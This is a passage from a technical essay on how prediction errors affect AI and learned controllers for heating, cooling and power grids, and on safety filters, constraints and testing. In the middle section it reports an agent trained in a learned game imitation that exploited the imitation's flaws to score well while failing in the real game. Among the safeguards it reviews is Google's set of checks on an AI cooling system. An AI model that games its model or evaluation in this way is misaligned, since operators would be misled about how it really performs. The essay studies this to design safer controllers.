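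The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has compared these simulations with what happened. NERC (2025) analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-connected plants unexpectedly cut their output, by almost 15,000 MW in total. In one of them, a routine fault near Odessa, Texas, in 2022 led to the loss of 2,555 MW from solar and conventional plants, according to pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026). The Texas grid's frequency fell from 60 to 59.7 Hz.

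*Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (NERC, May 2025) reported that planning studies had not predicted the major events. NERC's own studies couldn't reproduce them afterwards either, which is more worrying because by then the analysts knew which line had failed and how the plants had responded.

Some of the models clearly had wrong parameters. NERC asked plant owners for their equipment settings and compared them with three versions of the plant's model: the values the owner reported, the owner's model file, and the file that planners use to simulate the whole grid. The table shows how often the equipment settings matched the model.

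| Setting | Values the owner reported | Owner's model file | Grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 44% | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 42% | 41% | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 43% | 42% | 35% |

Most models were right about whether a plant would respond, but more than half were wrong about how strongly. Suppose a 100 MW plant is set to cut its output by 20% for each 1% that the frequency is too high. When the frequency is 0.5% too high, the plant cuts 10 MW, but a model with half that setting predicts a cut of 5 MW. The percentages count only matches, so they don't show how large the typical mismatch was. This sort of error is fairly easy to fix once someone knows the setting, but many owners had trouble finding theirs without the manufacturer's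 help. A software update may also make a correct model wrong by resetting the equipment to its factory values, so NERC tells owners to check for this after every update.

Other failures come from the equations. Planners often use standard models with general equations meant to suit many makes of inverter. NERC accepts these for simulating the whole grid, but recommends models of the specific equipment for detailed reliability studies. *Inverter Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, published by MRO, one of the regional bodies under NERC, says that engineers could once rely on well-established electromagnetic principles, but that the behaviour of inverters depends much more on the manufacturer's design.

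Many planning models also describe the voltage only by its size and timing, averaged over each 17-millisecond cycle. Some inverters disconnect because of a sudden jump within a single cycle, which these models can't represent whatever their settings. Planners need a more detailed simulation of the wave to predict these disconnections, and it takes longer to run. NERC doesn't estimate how much of the lost 15,000 MW came from wrong settings and how much from wrong equations.

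Data centres have since caused a similar problem in reverse. In July 2024 a failed lightning arrester on a transmission line caused six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. Data centres in the area switched to backup power, and about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, which grid operators hadn't anticipated, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. NERC later found that modelling tools couldn't predict how 77% of the 33,282 MW of operating data-centre demand it examined would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which asked grid companies to improve the models, among other things.

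A data centre's response can depend on things that ordinary models of demand leave out. For example, its backup system might be programmed to disconnect it from the grid after the third voltage dip in a minute. A model that calculates demand only from the present voltage will be wrong at the third dip, however its parameters are adjusted, because it doesn't count the earlier ones.

New rules are meant to provide better evidence of how well the models match real events. One standard requires inverter-connected plants to record faults at 64 samples per cycle. Further standards on checking the models went to the US energy regulator in November 2025 and were still under review in February 2026, according to *IBRWG Update* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator.

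This is not evidence that learned models would have done better. Serious disturbances are rare, so a neural network would have few examples to learn from, and a software update that changes an inverter's settings would make its training data out of date too. The recordings could help improve both kinds of model. For now, if an AI agent used the physical models to plan its actions on a grid, their errors would carry over into its plans.

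### Why small errors fade in a house and can grow in a grid

When a controller feeds a model its own predictions, each step starts from the error left by the one before. If the model adds a constant bias b at every step and multiplies any existing error by a factor a, then

next error = a × present error + b

error after n steps = b × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

For the illustrative house, the simple hourly step used in the preheating example gives a = 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. If the predicted temperature is too high, the model predicts too much heat loss, which removes about 8% of the error each hour. With a bias of 0.05 °C an hour, the prediction is off by about 0.55 °C after 24 hours. The error never exceeds 0.65 °C, because at that point the extra heat loss removes 0.05 °C an hour and cancels the bias.

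When almost nothing leaks away, as in a battery or a water tank, the model's factor is close to 1 and its errors add up. In a system that amplifies deviations, the factor is greater than 1. The table uses the same bias of 0.05 in all three cases.

| Steps | House (a = 0.92) | No leakage (a = 1) | Amplifying system (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
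| 12 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 4.42 |
| 48 | 0.64 | 2.40 | 48.0 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart for the first six steps, so a test of short forecasts could give equally good results for a model that is safe to use a day ahead and one that is useless by then.

A bias of 0.05 °C an hour in the illustrative house corresponds to about 0.3 kW of heat that the model leaves out, roughly what three people give off. The resulting error of half a degree after a day is probably acceptable for day-ahead planning, particularly if the controller replans every hour from a new reading. The error eventually levels off at the hourly bias multiplied by the time constant, so it is larger in heavy, well-insulated buildings, where errors persist for longer. With a time constant of 40 hours instead of 13, the same bias leads to an error of 0.9 °C after a day and eventually 2 °C.

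The model and the real system each have their own factor a. A neural network that has learned the wrong heat loss can amplify errors even though the house does not, like the earlier network that predicted an unheated house would warm in freezing weather. A heat balance with positive R and C can't amplify errors if the time step is short compared with the time constant.

A grid in normal operation also damps small deviations, but a disturbance can push equipment past a threshold. Suppose a solar farm disconnects when the voltage falls below 90% of normal. If the model predicts a dip to 91% and the voltage falls to 89%, an error of two percentage points makes the model miss the loss of the whole plant. That loss changes the voltage and frequency elsewhere, which may push other plants past their own thresholds.

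In 2021, also near Odessa, a fault that cut 192 MW of generation triggered the loss of another 1,100 MW of solar power at plants up to 200 miles away, according to pv magazine USA's *NERC Category 2 wake-up call* (2026). Frequent replanning offers little protection against this, because an agent that replans every five minutes won't take its next reading until long after a 50-millisecond fault has caused the further loss. A building controller can correct a rough model as it runs, but a grid controller has to identify beforehand which thresholds it might cross, and keep well away from them when the model is uncertain.

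### How an optimiser finds a model's mistakes

The errors discussed so far come from new conditions. A controller that searches for the best plan adds another problem, since a plan can look good either because it is good or because the model overestimates how well it will work.

Suppose that every possible plan for heating the house tomorrow would cost $5. The model's predictions scatter around that figure with a typical error of 20 cents, independently for each plan. If the optimiser compares 10 plans, the lowest predicted cost will be about $4.69. With 100 plans it falls to about $4.50, and with 10,000 to about $4.23. The chosen plan still costs $5, so comparing more plans only selects a larger prediction error, even though the model's average accuracy hasn't changed.

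A real model's errors aren't independent from one plan to the next, which helps explain why simple physical models often do well in control. If the thermal resistance R is wrong, the predictions for every plan are off in a similar way, so the best plan often still ranks first. A neural network with thousands of weights can predict too good a result for one plan and too poor a result for the next. This may partly explain why the neural network in Raisch and colleagues' study predicted temperature well in simulated buildings but controlled them far worse than an RC network did.

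An optimiser can also exploit errors in a physical model. Suppose an engineer assumes that a heat pump always delivers 3 kWh of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, when in the cold hours before dawn it delivers only 2. Electricity costs 10 cents before dawn and 14 cents in the afternoon. In the model, a kilowatt-hour of heat therefore costs 3.3 cents before dawn and 4.7 cents in the afternoon, so the optimiser moves as much heating as it can to the early morning. The true cost then is 5 cents, more than in the afternoon. The error might have gone unnoticed with a controller that ignored prices, but this one concentrates its heating in the hours when the model is most wrong.

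The best-known example of an agent exploiting errors in a learned world model comes from *World Models* (2018) by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In one version, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. It had learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting properly in the imitation but not in the real game.

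Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game more random to stop the agent from relying on any particular flaw in it. With a suitable amount of randomness, the agent survived for 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. With more randomness, the learned game became too difficult to learn from, and the agent's score in the real game fell again.

An engineer can do something similar with a heat balance by training a policy on many versions of the house, with R ranging from 1.8 to 2.2. The policy would learn to start heating early enough for the versions that lose heat faster, but it would then start too early in a house that holds its heat well. The range should therefore be no wider than the engineer's actual uncertainty about R.

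### Ensembles, penalties and short rollouts

A more targeted remedy is to estimate where the model is likely to be wrong. Developers train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and use them as an ensemble. The networks tend to agree where there are many examples and to differ where there are few. The controller can then treat disagreement as a cost:

score of a plan = average predicted cost + k × spread of the predictions

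For example, an unusual plan might have an average predicted cost of $4.60 with a spread of 50 cents, while a familiar plan might average $4.80 with a spread of 5 cents. Without the penalty for spread, the optimiser chooses the unusual plan. With k = 1, adding the spread to the average gives scores of $5.10 and $4.85, so it chooses the familiar plan.

The same idea works with physical models. In the windy-night example, a controller could simulate both versions of the house and preheat in case the leakier one is right, without knowing which engineer divided the losses correctly.

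The best evidence from real buildings comes from BCOOLER, a cooling agent built by Luo and colleagues, which penalised actions on which the networks in its ensemble disagreed. Its savings came from the whole agent, including its expert checks and limits on actions, so they don't show how much the ensemble contributed.

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same error because they learn from the same records. If the records lack excitation, ten networks may give nearly the same wrong estimate of the effect of heating. Ten networks trained only on summer data from the Hebei office might all predict that a faster fan always cools the room. Low disagreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right, although high disagreement is a good reason to distrust it.

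The penalty also discourages the actions that would reduce the uncertainty. If k is large, the controller stays close to what the old controller did, gathers more of the same data and never tests whether the unusual plan would have been cheaper. An owner may prefer this caution in a hospital or a data centre. Elsewhere, engineers can schedule small tests when a mistake would do little harm, then retrain the networks on the results.

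Short rollouts limit how much error accumulates. The agent starts from a real reading, uses the model for only a few steps, and relies on a learned value estimate for everything after that. With the bias of 0.05, stopping after three steps instead of 24 cuts the error in the illustrative house from 0.55 to 0.14 °C, a factor of four. In the amplifying system it cuts the error from 4.4 to 0.17, a factor of about 27. Short rollouts therefore help most in systems where errors grow, and less in buildings.

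The drawback is also greater for buildings, because the value estimate then has to cover nearly all the slow effects that preheating depends on, and it has errors of its own. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will favour actions whose value is overestimated, for the same reason that the optimiser found plans whose costs were underestimated. A common fix is to use one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value, so that an error in one doesn't automatically appear in the other.

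The office tests by Yang and colleagues include two general-purpose methods that use short predicted sequences, called rollouts. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) trains its policy partly on these rollouts, and model-based value expansion (MBVE) uses them to improve its value estimates. Averages and variation cover three training runs of each controller, in familiar summer conditions.

| Controller | Energy | Variation between runs |
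|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 138.5 kWh | ± 1.7 |
| RL with a long memory, no world model | 149.3 kWh | ± 2.9 |
| MBVE | 150.7 kWh | ± 5.9 |
| MBPO | 151.0 kWh | ± 3.1 |
| Q-network, no world model | 154.6 kWh | ± 5.2 |
| MPC with a learned model | 182.3 kWh | ± 1.6 |

MBPO and MBVE used 2 to 3% less energy than the Q-network without a world model, but that difference is within the variation between runs. An agent with a long memory did at least as well without any rollouts. Short rollouts alone don't seem to help much in this office. MPC, which compared sequences of actions in the learned model, did much worse than all the other methods. The optimiser may have exploited the model's errors, but MPC considered so few plans that a poor search is at least as likely an explanation.

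ADAPT and the team's earlier controller also use short rollouts, but their world models hold the present action constant. This prevents the controller from searching for a sequence of actions that happens to look good in the model. Using the predicted rewards slightly reduced the earlier controller's energy use, but neither study compared this design with an ensemble or an uncertainty penalty. Both studies also ran in simulators, where the next reading the controller receives also comes from a model.

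## Keeping actions within limits during operation

A penalty for uncertainty makes a controller more cautious, but it doesn't set a limit on how cold the house may get. Engineers enforce such limits in four main ways, with quite different guarantees.

| Method | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Price on violations | The controller pays for every degree and hour outside the limits | Nothing at any particular moment |
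| Constraint in MPC | The optimiser accepts only plans that stay within the limits | Predicted temperatures stay within the limits, if any plan can achieve this |
| Constrained RL | Training adjusts the price until total violations fit a budget | The average total stays within the budget, if training succeeds |
| Safety filter | Software checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary | The system stays within the limits, if the filter's model is accurate enough |

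Limits on actions are much easier to enforce than limits on their results. Software can refuse every setpoint below 17 °C because the controller chooses the setpoint. The controller doesn't choose the room temperature, so enforcing a limit on it requires either a prediction or a quick reaction to thermometer readings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this difference in BCOOLER, the agent in the Google and Trane chiller trials. BCOOLER could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, but it could only predict whether later sensor readings would. If it found no action that seemed safe, the existing controller took over.

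### Soft and hard limits

Liebeskind and colleagues measure how far the temperature T is outside its limits at each step:

violation = max(0, lower limit − T) + max(0, T − upper limit)

A soft limit puts a price w on this violation, while a hard limit forbids it:

soft: minimise the expected total of (energy + w × violation)

hard: minimise the expected total of energy, subject to violation = 0 at every step

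Suppose heat costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the lower limit in the illustrative house is 18 °C. Each degree the house settles below that limit reduces its heat loss by 0.5 kW and saves 2.5 cents an hour. If the penalty for violating the limit is 2 cents per kelvin-hour, letting the house cool costs less than heating it, so the controller leaves the heating off. At 3 cents, it keeps the house at 18 °C. The simulated Brussels house behaved similarly. At the lowest penalties, the cheapest policy was never to heat, which left the house an average of seven degrees outside its limits for two weeks.

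Whenever a hard limit is achievable, a soft limit gives the same result if its penalty is above a certain level, here 2.5 cents. Engineers call such a penalty exact. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that an exact penalty must grow in proportion to the violation. If the penalty is instead 25 cents times the square of the violation, the controller will settle 0.05 °C below the limit, because the penalty for the first few hundredths of a degree is almost zero. Designers often add a squared term anyway, to discourage large violations.

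MPC also needs a soft limit for times when no plan can meet the strict one. Suppose the illustrative house is at 18 °C at 03:00 and must reach 20 °C by 07:00. Four hours at 12 kW bring it only to 19.64 °C. The usual remedy is a slack variable s, which relaxes the limits at a high price ρ:

lower limit − s ≤ predicted T ≤ upper limit + s, with s ≥ 0

cost = energy + ρ × s

The optimiser now sets s to 0.36 °C and runs the heating at full power, which is the best anyone could do by then.

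### A budget for violations

Constrained RL sets a budget d for the total violation:

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected total violation ≤ d

The usual training method gives the agent a price λ for violations, called a Lagrange multiplier, and keeps adjusting it:

λ ← λ + η × (estimated total violation − d), kept between 0 and a cap

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. With a budget of 10 kelvin-hours a week and η = 0.1, an estimate of 14 kelvin-hours raises the weight by 0.4, and an estimate of 8 lowers it by 0.2. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to guess the right weight.

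But the budget applies to an average over many runs. An agent could meet a budget of 7 kelvin-hours a week by letting the house get one degree too cold for an hour each day, or by staying within the limits for nine weeks and then letting the house get seven degrees too cold for ten hours in the tenth. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list Lagrangian methods among the hard-constraint methods that address RL's lack of guarantees at each step. That seems to overstate what Lagrangian methods do, since a limit on an expected total allows both patterns.

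### Why strict limits still failed in the Brussels house

Liebeskind and colleagues tested hard limits in MPC and in constrained versions of their two learning algorithms. The table compares hard limits with soft limits at a weight of 2, the highest weight that all three algorithms shared. The values are averages over the same two-week tests as before.

| Algorithm | Electricity, soft | Electricity, hard | Discomfort, soft | Discomfort, hard |
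|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 kWh/m² | 2.30 kWh/m² | 6.5 kelvin-hours | 4.3 kelvin-hours |
| SAC | 2.11 kWh/m² | 2.81 kWh/m² | 13.1 kelvin-hours | 7.5 kelvin-hours |
| DDPG | 2.13 kWh/m² | 2.76 kWh/m² | 14.3 kelvin-hours | 12.7 kelvin-hours |

Hard limits raised electricity use by about 7% in model predictive control (MPC) and about 30% in reinforcement learning (RL), and every controller still broke the comfort limits. With hard limits, DDPG, an RL algorithm, improved comfort slightly, but the improvement was much smaller than the variation between its training runs. MPC with hard limits used 8% less electricity than the standard reactive controller, while both RL controllers with hard limits used at least 10% more than the standard controller.

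In this 192 m² house, the last improvements in comfort took much more electricity per kelvin-hour avoided than earlier ones. Moving from the highest shared weight to hard limits took about 13 kWh for every kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG, compared with less than 0.6 kWh at weights between 0.05 and 0.4.

No controller could have stayed within the limits all the time, because a test could start with the house already outside them. The house has no cooling, so if it was too warm, the controller could only wait for it to cool down. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore had to implement the hard limits as very large penalties for violations. The MPC model also had small errors, and the learners were trained to limit only the expected total of their violations.

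Because some violation was unavoidable, the multiplier rose to its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The team had set the budget d to zero, and a violation can't be negative, so the update could raise the multiplier but never lower it. Once at the cap, the multiplier acted as a fixed penalty weight, fifty times the weight of 2 in the comparison. Ordinary DDPG trained with a weight of 100 used only 2.5% more electricity than constrained DDPG. The 30% increase therefore depends on the cap that the team chose. The MPC result depends less on such a choice, because raising its penalty weight from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7%.

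If the budget were above zero and the learner could meet it, the multiplier would be able to settle. But the owner would then be limiting total discomfort instead of setting a temperature that the house must never go below.

### Checking one action at a time

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling agent that learned by imitation and then had a safety filter correct its actions. It caused far fewer temperature violations than an agent with penalties in its reward, and still saved substantial power.

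*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that detects danger, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when and how to step in. The monitor has to look ahead because a system can be within its limits and already be certain to break them. For example, when the example house is at 18.5 °C and the outside air is at −10 °C, the house loses more than 14 kW, but the heater can supply only 12 kW. Even with the heater at full power, the temperature will fall below 18 °C in about an hour and a half.

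When it is 0 °C outside, 9 kW is enough to hold the house at 18 °C, so the heater can keep the house within the limit if it starts at or above 18 °C. Engineers call this range of indoor temperatures an invariant set. For this heater and an 18 °C limit, it exists only while the outdoor temperature stays at −6 °C or above.

Many filters keep the system inside its invariant set with a barrier condition. Let h be the margin above the limit, here T − 18. The rule restricts how much of this margin the controller may use in one step:

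h(predicted next temperature) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present temperature)

With γ = 0.5, the controller may use up to half the margin each hour. Suppose the house is at 18.5 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and an agent proposes 3 kW of heating to save money.

1. The margin is 0.5 °C, so the house must be at 18.25 °C or above in an hour.
2. At 18.5 °C the house loses 9.25 kW. With 3 kW of heating it would cool by 0.96 °C, to 17.54 °C, so the proposal fails.
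3. The house may cool by only 0.25 °C, which corresponds to a deficit of 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.6 kW. The filter raises the heating to 9.25 − 1.6, or about 7.6 kW.

If the agent had proposed 8 kW, the filter would have passed it on unchanged. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a parameter γ to adjust how early the filter intervenes. At γ = 1, the house only has to end the hour at 18 °C or above, and 6 kW is enough. Lowering γ to 0.1 makes the filter intervene earlier by requiring at least 18.45 °C, which takes 8.9 kW.

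A physical model can keep an agent's actions within limits even if the agent's own model is inaccurate or it has no model at all. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a learned cooling agent whose actions pass through a thermodynamic model, which reduced violations while the agent explored. An owner can therefore use a neural network to look for savings and a heat balance to enforce the limits.

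### When the filter's model is wrong

The filter calculated 7.6 kW using a thermal resistance R of 2. If R is really 1.8, the house loses 10.3 kW and ends the hour at 18.09 °C instead of 18.25 °C, which uses more than 80% of its margin instead of half. If the agent keeps proposing too little heat, the filter will allow about 8.7 kW in the following hour, and the house will cool to 17.9 °C. It eventually settles at about 17.7 °C, below the limit, even though the filter calculates every hour that its action is safe.

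The standard repair is to add an error margin c to the barrier condition:

h(predicted next temperature) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present temperature)

An engineer who knows only that R is between 1.8 and 2 can calculate that the prediction will be at most 0.16 °C too warm after an hour. With c = 0.16, the filter requires a predicted 18.41 °C and raises the heating to 8.7 kW. The house then ends the hour at 18.25 °C, as intended, if R is 1.8, but the extra kilowatt is unnecessary if R is 2. Over a long cold spell, the filter keeps the better-insulated house (R = 2) at 18.32 °C or above, which takes just under 2% more heat than keeping it at 18 °C.

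*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) gives a version of the condition that handles both a wrong parameter and bounded disturbances, such as gusts of wind. An engineer can check this version without knowing the parameter's true value. Another option is to accept a small risk. If hourly predictions have a typical error of 0.1 °C and the errors follow a bell curve, aiming for 18.16 °C keeps the house above 18 °C about 95% of the time. This requires knowing how the errors are distributed, as well as how large they can get.

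If the margin is too large, the filter may have no action it can permit. At 18 °C, the heater can warm the illustrative house by at most 0.46 °C in an hour, so with c = 0.5 even full power would fail the test. A margin also cannot make up for a heater that is too small. When it is −4 °C outside, a house with an R of 1.8 needs 12.2 kW to stay at 18 °C, slightly more than the heater can deliver.

The prediction error is usually unknown in advance. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a large margin already known to be safe and uses operating data to decide when a smaller one is enough. In its simplest example, each candidate margin has an evidence score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 whenever the prediction error stays within the margin and by 0.55 whenever it doesn't. When the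 score reaches 20, the test accepts that the risk of exceeding the margin has been below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of accepting wrongly. If the error never exceeds the margin, this takes 62 hourly readings, or about two and a half days.

Trakas and colleagues tested their full method on a simulated robot in a maze. The barrier condition failed when the robot used its safety margin too quickly, even if it didn't hit anything. With no error margin, the robot reached its goal in 48.7 seconds, and the condition failed 24.9% of the time. The largest error margin eliminated the failures but increased the time to 54.4 seconds. In one setting, the adaptive method took 51.3 seconds with 7.4% failures, well below the 30% risk the team had chosen to allow.

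Past evidence may not apply in the future, so the method also needs a limit on how fast the risk can rise. This matters in buildings because the error caused by a wrong R grows as the weather gets colder, so a margin that passed every test in October could be too small in January.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention algorithms for power systems that can prove the largest error a physics-informed model can make relative to the full equations. This bound gives a reliable margin for the approximation, but it can't be used to detect wrong settings in the equations themselves, such as those NERC found in its plant models.

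### Planning a way back

Looking one hour ahead isn't enough when the limit is about to change. In the preheating example, the house is at 18 °C at 01:00 and must be at 20 °C by 07:00. If the agent proposes 9 kW for the first hour, the house stays at 18 °C, which satisfies the barrier condition for the night-time limit. But five hours at full power from 02:00 would then bring the house only to 19.98 °C, just short of the temperature required at 07:00.

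A predictive safety filter would detect this because it searches for a whole plan that begins with the proposed action, stays within the limits, and ends in a state from which a simple local controller can keep the system safe. Here that state could be any temperature a little above 20 °C, since an ordinary thermostat with a 12 kW heater can hold it. The filter finds no such plan starting with 9 kW, so it raises the first hour's heating to 9.2 kW, the smallest change that allows one.

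If the house's R is actually 1.8, its temperature is 17.9 °C at 02:00, and no plan can reach 20 °C in time. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter then carries out the rest of the last plan that passed. Here, that plan runs the heating at full power until morning, which brings the house to 19.2 °C. The paper's full method tightens the limits along the plan to allow for model error, which is also why the barrier condition needs a margin.

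Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

Shielding is simpler than a barrier filter and needs no optimiser, but it interferes more than necessary. The software simulates the agent's action followed by a fixed backup policy, such as full power. If the simulation breaks a limit, the backup policy takes over at once. In the earlier example, shielding would replace the proposed 3 kW with 12 kW, whereas the barrier filter chose 7.6 kW.

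Engineers can also calculate the entire safe set in advance. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each temperature can take 100 values, a model with one temperature has 100 states to check, while the five-temperature model of the Brussels house has 10 billion.

*Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows that an active filter can also make a stable control loop less stable, or even unstable, while still keeping the system within its safety limit. In a heating system, for example, the power might keep swinging up and down even though the room never gets too cold.

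### A filter that needs no building model

Some limits don't depend on how the building responds. A grid operator may ask a building to use no more than a certain amount of energy during a few busy hours, and a meter can show how much is left. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, base their filter on this calculation:

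average power allowed = energy left in the budget / time left

The filter lets the agent depart from this average by an amount that depends on the room temperature and the electricity price. In simulations of a Swiss flat, the agent met every request from the grid operator and cut energy use and cost by up to half compared with a rule-based controller. It broke the comfort limits slightly more often with the filter than without it.

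The illustrative house can show the same side effect. Suppose it starts at 20 °C with a budget of 24 kWh of heat for four hours, and the agent uses 12 kWh in the first hour. The filter then allows an average of 4 kW, and the house cools to 17.7 °C by the end. A barrier filter with a limit of 18 °C would have required 7.7 kW in the last hour. Each filter enforces only the limit it was given, so the owner has to decide beforehand which limit to relax if they conflict.

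### Protections that don't trust the controller

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) argues that better training can make dangerous actions rarer, but that comprehensive guarantees must come from outside probabilistic learning, especially from models based on established science. The paper is about robots that care for people, but the argument applies equally to cooling plants.

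Using a physical model only partly solves the problem, since the filter with the wrong R was entirely physical and still let the house get too cold. A separate thermostat is simpler, because it works without values for R or C, and it can protect the house better. Suppose it switches the heating to full power whenever the house falls below 18.2 °C. If the agent sets 3 kW at 18.5 °C and R is 1.8, the house reaches 18.2 °C in about 16 minutes, and full power is then enough to warm it again.

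This works because the heater acts quickly and has spare capacity. The same thermostat can't get the house from 18 to 20 °C by 07:00 if the controller fails at 05:00. With slow underfloor heating, the house could also cool further before the heat arrives. Fallback controllers are therefore reliable for limits they can still meet after taking over, but deadlines and slow equipment require prediction.

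Google combined both kinds of protection when it let an AI system control data-centre cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safeguards:

- estimates of uncertainty, so that the system discards actions in which it has little confidence
- two layers of checks, first against limits set by the operators and then by the local control system against its own
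- continuous monitoring for violations
- automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation
- a smooth transfer during failover, to avoid sudden changes
- constant communication between the cloud software and the site
- the site's existing rules as a backup controller
- human override at any time

Of these, only the uncertainty estimates come directly from the neural networks. The local checks and the backup rules would still work if the networks' predictions were completely wrong. But the system switches to the backup rules after a violation, so operators must set the limit far enough from danger to give the backup time to act.

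Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao nevertheless report that at launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was around 30% better. These are the companies' own figures, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safeguards were triggered.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL agent for a hotel's cooling valves that follows the same principle, with the rule that "safety is structural, not learned". Fixed software limits each change to 10 percentage points of valve opening per five-minute cycle, ignores very small changes and holds each new position for three cycles. It also returns the agent to an advisory role if the agent's measured violation rate reaches 60%, which seems a loose threshold. The forecasting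 part of the system keeps a rule-based controller as a fallback.

These limits would apply however badly the agent was trained, but they don't make every permitted sequence of actions safe. An agent could close a valve completely in ten permitted steps while the room gets hotter. The speed limit would then delay recovery, because reopening the valve takes at least 50 minutes. So far the agent has given advice for 104 units but hasn't controlled them, so there is no evidence of how well the limits work in occupied rooms.

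A safeguard's independence also depends on its sensors. If a thermometer near a stove reads two degrees too high, an MPC controller, a filter and a backup thermostat that all use it will let the house cool to 16 °C while the thermometer reads 18 °C. The separate sensors in the Indiana trial made learning harder, but they meant that a fault in the controllers' sensor wouldn't have stopped the thermostat from holding its setpoint.

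### Harm that no single limit detects

The Indiana house had protections besides the ban on setpoints below 17 °C. Mulayim and colleagues note that the thermostat's software restricted the setpoints it would accept, and that imitating the old controller was meant to keep the RL agent from behaving erratically in its first days. The occupants still complained. A 17 °C floor protects against a dangerously cold house, but it doesn't prevent the temperature from averaging more than a degree below the occupants' preference for a month.

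Wear also builds up over many actions. A heat pump that starts every 15 minutes starts 96 times a day, and each start may be within every limit on power and temperature. Mulayim and colleagues suggest penalizing rapid changes in future versions, to reduce frequent switching and make the equipment last longer.

Slow harms like these need limits on running totals, such as kelvin-hours per week or compressor starts per day. The budgets used in constrained RL suit these harms because discomfort and wear accumulate. But an agent trained to meet a budget on average can still exceed it in a particular house, so separate software should track the total and, if it exceeds the budget, alert someone or hand over to the old controller.

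Some harms appear only when many buildings act together. Suppose 100,000 houses like the illustrative one run the same software and begin preheating at 01:00, each raising its heat output from 9 to 12 kW. If their heat pumps deliver three units of heat per unit of electricity, demand on the grid jumps by 100 MW, even though every house stays within its own limits. Fallback controllers can cause the same problem if a cloud service fails and all the houses return to the same timetable at once.

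Local protection can itself cause problems for the wider grid. When data centres switched to backup power in July 2024 to protect their servers, the grid suddenly lost their demand. A stricter interlock at each site might have made them disconnect even sooner. Preventing this requires a limit on the whole group, such as a grid operator's rule on how much demand may disconnect or return at the same time.

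## Testing and proving a controller before it is trusted

Before an owner lets a new controller run a building, someone has to check whether its model is accurate, whether the controller meets its specification in that model, and whether it also does so in the real building. The specification is the designers' written list of limits and goals. Each of these three checks needs its own evidence, because a controller can meet the whole specification in a simulated house with the wrong thermal resistance (R) and still leave the real house cold.

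| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts with site records | How accurate the model is for actions the old controller took | The effects of other actions |
| Emulator test | How the controller performs on the simulated days | Other days, and differences between emulator and building |
| Advisory trial | Whether forecasts, data links and proposals make sense on site | What the proposals would have done |
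| Neural-network verification | Whether any input in a given range makes the network break a rule | Inputs outside the range |
| Reachability analysis | Every state the system can reach in the model | Errors in the model |

### Emulators and advisory trials

Liebeskind and colleagues chose ten two-week periods before testing their controllers in the BOPTEST emulator. They used five to select their algorithms' settings and kept the other five for testing, because a controller tuned on the test weeks would look better than it is.

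Even a perfect score on a few periods is weak evidence. If a serious failure occurs in a share p of all possible periods, then

chance of n periods without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

A controller with a 45% chance of failing in each period would still get through five periods without a failure 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 5% per period, an engineer needs 59 periods without a failure, and the result applies only to the emulator.

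In an advisory trial, the agent receives live data and proposes setpoints while the existing system stays in control. This exposes the agent to problems that emulators usually leave out, such as faulty sensors and lost messages. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a controller and a simulation often work at different time steps, so extra software has to keep them synchronised with the building. An advisory trial can reveal failures in that software before the agent takes control.

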